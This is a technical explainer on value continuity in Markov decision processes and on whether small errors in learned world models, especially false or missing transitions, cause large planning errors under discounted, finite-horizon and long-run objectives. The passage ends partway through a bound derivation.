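# Do value continuity guarantees protect planning with learned world models?

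## Planning with a learned model and what value continuity promises

A mathematical model of decision-making has value continuity when small errors in its transition probabilities (the chance of each outcome of each action) cause only small errors in the best payoff an agent can expect. The term appears in research on verifying reactive systems. Chatterjee (2011) proved the property for goals that extend over unlimited time in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*. The proof assumes that the model and the world allow exactly the same transitions.

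The question now matters in practice because many AI agents plan with models learned from data. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 such systems, including robots, web agents and programs that design experiments. A learned model's probabilities are never exactly right, and the model often assigns some probability to events that cannot happen. The harm depends largely on the objective. A small error of this kind does limited damage if later rewards count for less or the task ends after a few steps, but it can change the best achievable value from 0 to 1 if the agent has unlimited time.

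### A robot and a door

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A robot is in a room with a stiff door. The problem has two states, room and corridor, and two actions, push and wait. A push takes the robot into the corridor with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the room with probability 0.2. Waiting changes nothing. Once the robot is in the corridor, it stays there. It earns a reward of 1 on the step that takes it into the corridor and 0 on every other step.

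A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has observed so far. It may use the whole history and may randomize, although an ordinary discounted MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and does not randomize. The value of a policy at a given state is its expected payoff from that state. The value of a state, with no policy mentioned, is the expected payoff of the best policy from there.

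Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. One can read 1−γ as the chance that the process stops at each step with no further reward, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps. The value V of pushing until the door opens then satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because either the push works at once or the robot faces the same problem one step later, so V is about 0.976.

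A long-run objective has no discount or time limit. If the robot only has to reach the corridor at some point, pushing forever succeeds with probability 1, so the value is 1. Other long-run objectives are the average reward per step and visiting a state infinitely often. Chatterjee uses a general form called a parity objective, in which each state has a number and the agent succeeds if the lowest number it encounters infinitely often is even. Numbering the room 1 and the corridor 2 gives the goal of being in the corridor infinitely often.

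The support is the set of next states with probability above zero. After a push, the support is the room and the corridor, and after waiting it is only the room. Two models have the same support if this set is the same in both for every state and action. Chatterjee calls this structural equivalence.

Suppose the robot plans with a model that gives a push a 0.79 chance of success. The discounted value falls by about 0.0015, and the long-run value is still 1. Now suppose the door is locked, so the true chance is 0, but the model's probability is 0.01. The error is again 0.01. In the model, the discounted value is about 0.09 and the long-run value is 1, because a robot that can push forever will eventually get through a door that opens once in a hundred tries. The true values are both 0. Chatterjee uses a similar two-state example, in which the long-run gap stays at 1 however small the false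 probability is.

### Building and using a learned world model

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) describes a world model as a learned system that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, usually along with the reward. The training data are recorded trajectories of observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives maximum likelihood as the standard training objective. Developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the total log probability it assigns to the outcomes in the data.

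This objective penalizes mistakes about which transitions are possible very unevenly. Giving zero probability to a transition that occurs in the data makes the score infinitely bad. Assigning 1% of the probability to an impossible transition worsens the score by only about 0.01 per step (−log 0.99). Leaving out a transition that is possible but absent from the data doesn't worsen the score at all. So even a model with an excellent score can be wrong about which transitions are possible.

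In most current models, an encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and the model predicts the next latent state rather than the next raw image. An early system by Ha and Schmidhuber compressed a 64 × 64 colour image from 12,288 numbers to 32. Value continuity is harder to apply to such models because the theorems compare two sets of transition probabilities over the same states, and Zhu points out that a latent state need not correspond one to one with a state of the world.

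Some models output a probability distribution over next states, and others output a single prediction. For the stiff door, a distribution can put 0.8 on the corridor and 0.2 on the room. A model with a single prediction usually learns by regression, which minimizes the distance between prediction and outcome. Suppose the robot ends up at 0 metres if the door sticks and at 1 metre if it opens. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.8 metres, but the robot never ends up there. Zidan and colleagues list this averaging as a weakness of deterministic models. They also describe a family of models, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, that predict a representation of the next observation without reconstructing the observation itself.

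A single prediction amounts to probability 1 on one state, so it can match the world's support only where one outcome is possible. Common probabilistic output layers instead give weight to outcomes that cannot occur, because a softmax gives every category some probability and a Gaussian has positive density everywhere.

A planner picks actions by comparing futures predicted by the model. One common method is search. At each decision, the planner tries many action sequences in the model, the agent executes the first action of the best one, and the planner starts again from the new observation. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists PlaNet, TD-MPC and MuZero as systems of this type. The other method trains a policy inside the model. Dreamer and IRIS generate imagined trajectories and improve the policy on them by reinforcement learning, so the agent can act without searching. A single kind of model can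 support both methods. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) reports search-based planning in Flappy Bird and a policy trained on imagined play in Atari Boxing.

Both methods search for whatever scores highest in the model. The usual principle, which Zhu calls certainty equivalence, is to treat the learned model as an approximation of the true environment and optimize accordingly. Value continuity is the natural justification for this.

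### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"A slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong values" can mean at least three things. Let π be the best policy according to the model.

- **Close optimum:** the best achievable value in the model is close to the best achievable value in the world.
- **Good policy:** π, when the agent uses it in the world, earns nearly as much as the best policy there.
- **Accurate estimate:** the value that the model gives for π is close to what π earns in the world.

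A close optimum, a good policy and an accurate estimate can each occur without the other two. If the room has two doors, and the left one opens while the right one stays locked, a model that reverses them still has the same best long-run value as the world, 1. The optimum is therefore close, but the robot pushes the right-hand door forever and earns 0. If there is instead a single door that opens with probability 0.1 in the world and 0.9 in the model, pushing is the best policy in both. The policy is therefore good, but with γ = 0.9 the model's estimate is 0.99 and the robot earns about 0.53. Finally, if the door opens in the world but never in the model, and pushing carries a small energy penalty, the robot waits. The model's estimate of 0 is accurate, but the policy is useless because the robot never tries the door.

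The three claims compare only three numbers: the best value in the world, the best value in the model, and what π earns in the world. Any two of the claims therefore imply the third, with their errors added together. All three hold if every policy's value in the model is within ε of its value in the world. The model's best value is then within ε of both the best value in the world and what π earns there, and π falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε. These bounds assume that the planner finds the model's best policy, and a weaker search adds to π's shortfall.

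Chatterjee treats the continuity of values and the robustness of optimal strategies separately, and proves results on both under the same-support assumption. Grand-Clément shows that, for discounted payoffs, a policy's return is continuous in the transition probabilities whether or not the supports match. The proof cuts the return off after H steps. The truncated return is continuous because it is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities, and the discarded tail is at most r γ^H/(1−γ), where r is the largest absolute reward. Without discounting, the tail has no such bound, so the proof does not work.

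Continuity alone does not determine how small an error must be for its effects to be small. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which is compatible with continuity. The discounted error bound limits how large the effects of an error of a given size can be, and this limit grows with the effective horizon.

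### False and missing transitions

A transition is false if it has positive probability in the model but zero in the world, and missing if it can happen in the world but has zero probability in the model. *MEND* (2026), a method for detecting errors in world models, uses a slightly looser notion, counting a prediction as hallucinated if it has negligible probability under the true dynamics, however close it is to the real outcome. Some hallucinated states, such as one where a wall has dissolved, cannot follow from any action, while others could follow from a different action than the one the agent took.

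Errors of the latter kind occur even in very simple worlds. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built small deterministic worlds and withheld from training some transitions that were fully determined by the remaining transitions and the world's rules. Models trained to predict the next state fitted the training data but got under 1% of the withheld transitions right in worlds with inverse, commutative or composition rules. In 64% of their mistakes across the worlds tested, the models predicted the state that a different action leads to. If a model of a deterministic world assigns probability 1 to such a wrong state, it includes a false transition and omits the true one.

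What a support error does to a planner depends on where the transition leads.

| | Leads somewhere good | Leads somewhere bad |
|---|---|---|
| **False transition** | Overconfident. The model gives a locked door some chance of opening, and the robot keeps pushing. | Too cautious. The model includes a fall down stairs that do not exist, and the robot stays away from the door. |
| **Missing transition** | Too cautious. The door can open, the model rules it out, and the robot never tries. | Overconfident. There are stairs behind the door, the model rules out a fall, and the robot goes through. |

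"Good" and "bad" here mean better or worse than the outcomes a false transition displaces. Probabilities sum to 1, so giving probability to a false transition lowers the probability of other outcomes. If the false transition leads to a better state than those outcomes, it makes the planner overconfident.

The overconfident cells are more worrying than a count of errors suggests. A planner picks the option with the highest predicted reward, so it can choose one false route to a high reward over thousands of correctly predicted alternatives. *Second Thoughts* (2026), which combines search with policy training, notes that searching many alternatives can favour prediction errors. Zidan and colleagues describe the same danger, usually called model exploitation, for policies trained on long imagined trajectories. Excessive caution is less dramatic but can last longer, because a robot that never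 touches the door never collects the data that would correct its model.

One response is to use a robust MDP, which gives each action a set of possible transition distributions, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case payoff. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a game against an adversary called nature, which chooses the probabilities. If the set for the suspect door runs from 0 to 0.02, the worst case is a locked door, and the robot cannot count on getting through. If the set runs from 0.005 to 0.02, it excludes the true value of 0, and the robot still plans as if the door might open. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Givan and colleagues developed a version with an interval for each probability in the 1990s. In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui and,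 separately, Iyengar worked out the form in which nature chooses independently for each state and action. Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory in 2013.

Judging whether a guarantee covers a particular agent should start with the objective and the horizon, since these determine whether a small false probability can do large harm. If it can, the next step is to check whether the model and the world have the same support, and which transitions are possible given the data and the known rules of the environment. Models that predict a single next state need a measure of error suited to them. Choosing an uncertainty set and planning for its worst case makes sense only after these checks. The planner then needs testing to see whether it favors plans that exploit the model's errors. The results determine which false transitions to detect, what to correct in the model and how tightly to limit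 the planner.

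## Fix the objective and the horizon first

The counterexample in Chatterjee has two states, s0 and s1, and no actions. In the world, the process never leaves the state it starts in. The model is the same except that each step from s0 leads to s1 with probability ε, a false transition. This corresponds to the earlier example of the robot behind the locked door, where s0 is the room, s1 is the corridor, and the robot can only push.

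Suppose the goal is to visit s1 infinitely often. As with the locked door, the true value of s0 is 0 but the model's value is 1, because the model's probability of still being in s0 after t steps, (1−ε)^t, shrinks to 0 as t grows for any positive ε. Reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes the average wait a million times longer, but the model's value stays at 1 because the objective has no time limit.

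Under discounting, waiting has a cost. Let each step in s1 earn a reward of 1 and each step in s0 earn nothing. Staying in s1 forever is then worth 1/(1−γ), and multiplying every value by 1−γ gives a convenient scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the model's value v for s0 satisfies v = γ(ε + (1−ε)v), because one step later the process is either in s1, which is worth 1, or back where it started. Solving for v gives

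v = γε / (1 − γ + γε).

The true value is still 0, so v is also the size of the error. Similarly, with a deadline of H steps to reach s1, the model's value is 1−(1−ε)^H. With ε = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Objective | Model's value for s0 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach s1 within 100 steps | 0.095 | 0 |
| Reach s1 within 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 0 |
| Reach s1 within 10,000 steps | 0.99995 | 0 |
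| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Visit s1 infinitely often | 1 | 0 |

If the process stops with probability 1−γ at each step, v is the probability that the false exit opens before the process stops. An exit with ε = 0.001 takes 1,000 steps on average to open. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps will rarely see it open in the model, while one with a horizon of 10,000 steps nearly always will. Whether ε is small enough therefore depends on its product with the horizon.

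### Which goals have a horizon

A task's description doesn't always make clear whether its objective is long-run. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives a usable test for goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A goal has a finite horizon if there is some number H such that the first H steps always settle whether the agent has succeeded. "Reach the target within 50 steps" meets this condition. "Eventually reach the target" doesn't, because an agent that hasn't reached the target yet could still reach it later. "Never fall over" doesn't either, because an agent that hasn't fallen yet could still fall later.

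Yang and colleagues' examples include two standard control tasks, Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart-Pole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and they write the goal as "the pole always stays up". They write the Mountain Car goal as "the car eventually reaches the goal". Both goals have infinite horizons. But if the people running the Cart-Pole test stop it after 500 steps and count a standing pole as success, the goal has a horizon of 500 steps. So the same task can have a finite or infinite horizon, depending on how its designers define success.

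The distinction between finite and infinite horizons matters for learning as well as planning. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples fixed in advance, only if the goal has a finite horizon. This is because finitely many samples leave some error in the estimated dynamics and, as in Chatterjee's chain, even a tiny error can change the probability of achieving an infinite-horizon goal by any amount.

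*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for planning. It calls an objective robust if, for every MDP and every tolerance, all sufficiently accurate models yield policies within that tolerance of the best. Discounted reward is robust, but safety goals ("never leave this set of states") and average reward per step are not. In the two-state chain, the average reward from s0 is 1 in the model and 0 in the world, the same values as for the goal of visiting s1 infinitely often.

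### The simulation lemma and its tight form

The formula for the discounted error in the chain applies to one small example, but a general bound has to cover every MDP and every policy. Such a bound needs a measure of model error, usually the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. In the chain, the next-state distributions at s0 are (1, 0) in the world and (1−ε, ε) in the model, so their distance is ε.

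Take a model and a world with the same states, actions and rewards, and suppose that the total variation distance is at most ε for every state and action. Fix a policy and let D be the largest gap between its scaled values in the model and in the world. This gap can arise in two ways. The next-state distributions differ by at most ε, and since values lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most ε to the gap. Even when the next state is the same in both, its value may differ by up to D. Both effects arrive one step later, so D ≤ γ(ε + D), and therefore

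D ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

This is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration. Lobel and Parr's formula looks different because they measure error by the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, and they leave the values unscaled. Leaving the values unscaled puts (1−γ)² in the denominator. Comparing published bounds requires checking both conventions first.

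The lemma becomes useless at long horizons. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, it bounds the error at 10 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Lobel and Parr explain that the recursion adds a new error of ε at every step, even after the two processes have diverged, so the total misplaced probability it counts soon exceeds 1.

A better argument runs the model and the world side by side. As long as both are in the same state and take the same action, their next-state distributions share at least 1−ε of their probability. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly, so that they coincide with probability at least 1−ε, without changing how either process behaves on its own. Probabilists call this a coupling. The probability that the two processes have never separated after t steps is at least (1−ε)^t. Until they separate they earn identical rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most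 1 per step. The scaled gap is therefore at most

(1−γ) Σ γ^t (1 − (1−ε)^t) = γε / (1 − γ + γε),

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onward. This is exactly the error in the two-state chain. No MDP with a model error of ε can have a larger discounted gap for any policy, and the chain attains the limit.

Lobel and Parr reach the same bound by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps. Their worst case reverses Chatterjee's chain. The process starts in a state that earns 1 per step forever in the world, but the model adds a false exit to a state that earns nothing. They describe this error as equivalent to lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε).

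If the simulation lemma gives a bound of B, the tight bound is B/(1+B), so 0.1 becomes 0.09, 1 becomes 0.5 and 10 becomes 0.91. Keeping the gap below 0.05 requires ε below about 0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and below about 0.00005 at γ = 0.999, so a horizon ten times as long requires a tenth of the model error.

Since the bound holds for every policy, it also limits the gap between the optimal value in the model and the optimal value in the world. Csáji and Monostori (2008) state in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that the optimal discounted value is Lipschitz continuous in the transition probabilities, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in the probabilities. The constant grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

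Neither bound depends on whether the supports match. Under discounting, the chain's value gap is almost as large when the exit is possible in the world as when the door is locked. If the door opens with probability one in a million in the world, and with a probability 0.001 higher in the model, the supports match and the long-run value is 1 in both. At γ = 0.999, the discounted value is still 0.50 in the model but 0.001 in the world. The discounted value depends on how soon the exit opens, while the long-run value depends only on whether it can open at all, which is why Chatterjee's long-run bound requires matching supports.

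### When the bound is pessimistic

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the simulation lemma to justify a new training method for models. It cites Lobel and Parr for the view that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is structurally tight, and concludes that improvements must come from the training objective instead of a finer analysis. This holds in the worst case, but the value error for a particular model and policy can be far below the bound.

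An exact version of the simulation lemma shows when. A University of Washington lecture by Jamieson gives it as

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)^(−1) (P − P̂) V^π.

The left side is the error in the value of taking some action and then following policy π. P and P̂ are the transition probabilities in the world and in the model, and V^π is the policy's true value. The factor (P − P̂)V^π measures each one-step error by its effect on value, so mistaking one next state for another adds nothing if both have the same value under π. The inverse matrix gives the expected discounted visits to each state and action when π runs in the model, so errors at states and actions it never reaches there also add nothing.

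In the chain, the one-step error at s0 is ε, and under the model the process spends 1/(1−γ+γε) discounted steps in s0. The product of these two quantities and γ is exactly v. The ordinary simulation lemma is looser because it allows a full 1/(1−γ) discounted steps in s0, even though the false exit moves the process out of s0.

This helps with an audit only up to a point, because the visits are those of the policy under study, and the planner chooses that policy. A false transition is harmless for a policy that never reaches it, but it can become the most important entry in the model once the planner finds that it leads to a high reward.

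### Waiting for an exit that does not exist

So far the agent has had nothing to choose. Now let it either wait in s0 or take a safe option worth 0.3, for example by earning 0.3 on every step from then on. The model predicts the safe option correctly. A planner that trusts the model waits if v is above 0.3, which happens when

γ > 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7ε).

For ε = 0.001, the threshold is γ ≈ 0.9977, an effective horizon of about 430 steps. At γ = 0.99, the model's value for waiting is 0.09, below the 0.3 for the safe option, so the planner takes the safe option and loses nothing despite the false exit in the model. At γ = 0.999, the value for waiting rises to 0.50, so the planner waits and earns 0.

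A more accurate model only raises the effective horizon at which the planner starts waiting, from 44 steps with ε = 0.01 to about 4,300 with ε = 0.0001. Under the long-run goal, the planner waits whenever ε is positive and the safe option is worth less than 1.

The model's value for waiting rises smoothly with γ, but the agent's actual loss jumps from 0 to 0.3 at the threshold. Value continuity limits the size of such jumps but doesn't prevent them, because when two actions have nearly equal predicted values, a small change in those values can reverse the agent's choice.

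Replanning at every step doesn't help either. After each failed attempt, the agent is in s0 with the same model, so it makes the same comparison and waits again. It stops waiting only if it also updates the model. Even then, evidence accumulates slowly, since a real exit that opens with probability 0.001 per step would stay shut for 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

In general, the model's best policy falls short of the true best policy by at most twice the largest value error, so Lobel and Parr's tight bound on that error limits the loss to 2γε/(1−γ+γε). In the waiting example at γ = 0.999, this limit is about 1. The actual loss is 0.3, and it could not exceed 0.5 because the model's value is wrong for waiting but not for the safe option.

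The full factor of two requires errors in both directions. Both occur if the safe option is replaced with one that truly earns 1 forever, and the model contains a false exit from it to a worthless state, again with probability ε. The model then undervalues this option by exactly as much as it overvalues waiting. With ε = 0.001, the two predictions cross just above γ = 0.999, where both are about 0.5 and each is off by about 0.5. Beyond that point the planner waits and earns 0 when it could have earned 1, a loss of about twice the error in each prediction at the crossing.

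Alur and colleagues give a long-run example with the same outcome. It has a safety goal and two actions, and the model lowers two probabilities from 1 to 1−δ. For any positive δ, every policy that is optimal in the model succeeds with probability 0 in the world, where another policy succeeds with certainty.

A robot that must never leave a safe area could face this problem. In the world, staying in its room is always safe and the corridor always leads out of the area. In the model, each step in the room carries a probability δ of an accident, so an accident is certain over unlimited time, while the corridor has a probability δ of leading directly to a permanently safe place. The planner sends the robot into the corridor because the model's probability of staying safe forever is δ there and 0 in the room.

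Here the model's estimate for the chosen policy is off by only δ, so comparing predicted with actual performance would reveal almost nothing. With a discounted reward of 1 for each step in the safe area, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the predictions are about 0.91 for the room and 0.01 for the corridor, so the robot stays in the room.

### Deadlines

Finite-horizon results predate most work on learned world models. Müller (1997), in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?*, bounds the gap between the optimal values of two MDPs by working backwards from the final step. With n+1 steps to go, the bound at a state has three parts. The first is any difference in expected immediate reward. The second is the error from a wrong next-state distribution, which for total variation is the distance at that state times the range of the n-step values. The third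 is the expected n-step bound at the next state, maximized over actions. Müller discounts the last two parts by one step.

Unlike a bound that uses one ε for the whole model, this recursion accounts for where the errors are. For the two-state chain, it gives the exact gap at every horizon, and the scaled gap approaches γε/(1−γ+γε) as the number of steps grows. Müller proves the theorem for finite horizons and notes that most of the results extend to infinite ones. The theorem also covers distances other than total variation, some of which suit particular problems better.

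The coupling argument also applies to deadlines. If success depends only on the first H steps, the success probabilities in the model and the world differ by at most 1−(1−ε)^H, the chance that the two processes separate during those steps. The chain also attains this bound. If the objective is the average reward over H steps, an early separation can affect more of the rewards than a late one, and the tight bound in Lobel and Parr is 1 − (1−(1−ε)^H)/(εH). For ε = 0.001, this average-reward bound is about 0.05 at 100 steps, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.90 at 10,000.

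For a single suspect transition, a derivative can be more informative than a bound. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2019) considers a finite-horizon model in which a previously impossible transition receives a small probability ε. Under suitable conditions, the optimal value changes by approximately ε times a derivative that one can compute from the original model. The work was motivated by freight transport, where planners often leave rare events out of their models for lack of data and want to know which omissions matter most. These are missing transitions rather than false ones, but the same calculation can rank suspect transitions by the harm they could do.

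But the approximation is local. In the chain with a deadline, it predicts a change of εH. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 at 100 steps, close to the true change of 0.095, but an impossible 10 at 10,000 steps. The approximation can also miss a change of decision. For example, an agent might have to choose at the start between waiting for 1,000 steps and a safe option that succeeds with probability 0.3. If the exit doesn't exist, the safe option is clearly better, so the derivative of the optimal value is 0. But waiting looks better once ε passes about 0.00036, and at ε = 0.001 the model's optimal value is 0.63.

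### The horizon of a real planner

Planners that search in a learned model usually look only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) presents one that searches 6 steps ahead. It lists 3 steps as the official setting for TD-MPC2 and 15 as the length of the imagined trajectories on which DreamerV3 trains its policy. Over 15 steps, a false exit with probability 0.001 at each step opens only 1.5% of the time. But the number of steps searched is often not the horizon that matters, so a short search doesn't necessarily make these systems safe from small false probabilities.

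Many planners add an estimate of later rewards at the end of each imagined trajectory. If developers train this estimate on imagined data, every update reintroduces the error from the false exit. The estimate then converges to the model's value at the full discount factor, however short the trajectories are. That value is 0.50 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.999. If they train the estimate only on recorded transitions, the error enters only through the few steps of search.

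A moving deadline can also undo the protection of a short horizon. Suppose the safe option is a single gamble that succeeds with probability 0.3, and the planner maximizes the chance of success within the next five steps. The best plan in the model is to wait until the last step and then gamble, because waiting adds a small chance of an exit without reducing the gamble's chance of success. The agent waits one step and then plans again with five new steps ahead, so it never gambles. With a fixed deadline, it would gamble at the end and still succeed 30% of the time.

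The problem disappears if each step of delay loses enough reward. When the safe option gives a reward of 0.3 per step and s1 gives 1, each step of waiting loses 0.3, and the planner starts to wait only if it looks at least 430 steps ahead. Auditors of an agent that replans constantly should therefore check whether its score within the planning horizon falls when it postpones a useful action.

A shorter horizon limits how much the model's errors compound, but it also gives the planner less foresight. *HaM-World* tested this tradeoff on learned models by varying only the search horizon at test time. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal setting.

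One-step accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a model for a given horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three checkpoints of the world model LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task. At the longer horizon studied, the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner of the three. Changing only how far ahead the goal lay moved success rates between 12% and 54% under one computing budget and between 14% and 80% under another. Three checkpoints on one task are weak evidence, and the checkpoints also differed in how much context they used. Still, the result fits the theory, in which the effect of a one-step error depends on the horizon.

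The developer can also plan with a lower discount factor than the one in the real objective. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when the agent estimates its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true horizon. In the waiting example, if the real objective has γ = 0.999 but the planner uses 0.99, it takes the safe option. If the exit is false, it earns 0.3 instead of 0. If the exit is real, it earns about 0.2 less than the 0.50 it would have earned by waiting. Shortening the horizon therefore makes sense when false exits are a greater worry than missing slow but real ones.

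### Which limit comes first

Using a discount factor very close to 1 may not avoid the discontinuity for a developer with a long-run goal. It is a reasonable approach for a fixed model, because the discounted value of the chain approaches its long-run value as γ approaches 1. But model error is also supposed to approach 0, and the result depends on which limit is taken first.

The limit of the error γε/(1−γ+γε) depends on how ε goes to 0 and γ goes to 1. If ε goes to 0 first, with γ fixed below 1, the error goes to 0 and stays there as γ goes to 1. If γ goes to 1 first, with ε fixed above 0, the error goes to 1 and stays there as ε goes to 0. If the two move together, with ε = c(1−γ) for some positive constant c, the error approaches c/(1+c), which can be any value between 0 and 1.

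*Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games* (Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton, 2020) studies these joint limits, writing λ for 1−γ and letting the exit probability shrink as λ^a. In a chain that can switch in both directions between two states, the share of discounted time spent in the state it didn't start in approaches 1/2 if a is below 1, and 0 if a is above 1. If a = 1, the exit probability shrinks at the same rate as λ, and the share approaches 1/3. The results for one-way exits follow the same pattern, also divided at a = 1. The error from a false exit therefore vanishes only if the model improves faster than the horizon grows.

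Discounted bounds can't close this gap. Chatterjee notes that earlier bounds for discounted games become trivial as the discount factor approaches 1, and uses the same-support assumption to derive a bound that doesn't depend on the discount factor. A more recent bound has the same limitation as the earlier ones. *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (Neufeld and Sester, 2025) compares ordinary planning with planning for the worst case in an uncertainty set. The difference in value grows at most linearly with the size of the set, but for a fixed size the bound increases without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

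Translating the goal into discounted rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Alur and colleagues describe translations that preserve the optimal policies for any goal in linear temporal logic once γ is high enough, but the required γ depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In the waiting example, suppose the exit is real and opens with probability one in a million. Waiting is right for the long-run goal, but a discounted planner will wait only if its effective horizon is above about 430,000 steps. At that horizon, it will also wait for any false exit to which the model assigns a probability of at least one in a million.

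Alur and colleagues also prove a limit on translations built without knowing the transition probabilities. The translations they consider may add states and rewards, and take at most one step in the original environment for each step in the new one. No such translation can turn every safety task into a robust objective, such as discounted reward, while guaranteeing that nearly optimal policies for the new task are nearly optimal for the old one.

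Guarantees for long-run goals therefore require knowing more than the size of the error. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews earlier learning algorithms with such guarantees. One required knowing which transitions have nonzero probability, and others used the smallest positive transition probability in the environment.

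## Check whether model and world allow the same transitions

The same two facts, which transitions are possible and how unlikely the rarest one is, also give a bound on long-run values that contains no discount factor. Take a model and a world with the same states, actions and support. Let ε be the largest error in any single transition probability, η the smallest positive transition probability and |S| the number of states. Chatterjee proves that for any parity objective the best achievable values in the two differ by at most

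(1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

With η and |S| fixed, this goes to 0 as ε goes to 0, which is value continuity. The theorem also covers games in which an opponent works against the agent, even if both choose their actions at the same time.

The theorem takes η, the smallest positive probability, from only one of the two models, so it slightly understates the error when the other model has a smaller one. For example, a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 is a change of 20%, but the rise from 0.04 back to 0.05 is a change of 25%. Anyone putting numbers into the formula can avoid this by taking η as the smallest positive probability across both models, or by replacing η with η − ε, as an example in the paper's appendix does.

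### Why the bound needs no discount factor

Suppose the robot keeps pushing a damaged door. Each push opens the door with probability a, jams it permanently with probability b, and otherwise changes nothing. The door eventually opens with probability a/(a+b). With a = b = 0.01, this is 0.5. If the model overestimates a by 10% and underestimates b by 10%, it predicts 0.55. If it overestimates both by 10%, it still predicts 0.5, because the result depends only on the ratio of a to b.

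Freidlin and Wentzell found a formula of this kind for any Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the agent's policy is fixed. For a set of states that the process eventually leaves, the formula gives the probability of leaving through a particular exit. It uses selections of one outgoing transition from each state in the set, chosen so that the selected transitions never form a cycle. The denominator is the sum, over all such selections, of the product of their transition probabilities. The numerator is the same sum restricted to selections that lead from the starting state to the exit. For the damaged door, the set contains only the room, and the possible selections are "opens" and "jams", so the formula gives a/(a+b).

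Both sums add products of probabilities and subtract nothing. If every probability in the model is within a factor 1+ρ of its true value, then a product of |S| of them is within a factor (1+ρ)^|S|, and so is a sum of such products. The ratio of the two sums is then within a factor (1+ρ)^(2|S|). This argument would fail if the sums had minus signs, because subtraction can magnify relative errors, as when 0.50 − 0.49 doubles after 0.50 rises by 2%. An error of ε in a probability of at least η is a relative error of at most ε/η, so ρ is at most ε/η. The value therefore changes by a factor of at most (1+ε/η)^(2|S|), and since values are at most 1, it changes by at most the stated bound.

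This covers exit probabilities, and a step from Solan extends it to rewards. If the process stops at each step with probability 1−γ, its chance of stopping in a given state equals the share of discounted time it spends there. The scaled discounted value is therefore a weighted sum of exit probabilities. The discount factor appears in the numerator and the denominator, but it is the same in the model and the world, so it doesn't affect how much the ratio can change.

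Chatterjee extends Solan's result to chains with a separate discount factor for each state. The value of a parity objective is the limit of such discounted values as the discount factors go to 1 one after another. Unlike the simulation lemma's bound, this one is the same for all discount factors, so it still holds in the limit. The average reward per step is also a limit of discounted values, with one shared discount factor, so the same argument applies.

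For an MDP, the proof takes a policy that is optimal in one of the two models and applies it to both. Parity objectives have optimal policies that depend only on the current state and don't randomize, so each model then becomes a Markov chain. The two chains have the same support, so the result for chains applies.

The proof fails when the model and the world allow different transitions, because it relies on relative error. If a transition has probability 0.002 in the world and 0.003 in the model, the relative error is 50%. If it has probability 0 in the world and 0.001 in the model, the absolute error is the same, but the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite and so is the bound.

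### Large state spaces and rare transitions

The proof can be tightened by considering failure along with success. The probability of failure is a ratio with the same denominator, and its numerator also has only plus signs. The odds of success therefore change by at most a factor of (1+ρ)^(2|S|). This limits the change in value to

((1+ρ)^|S| − 1) / ((1+ρ)^|S| + 1),

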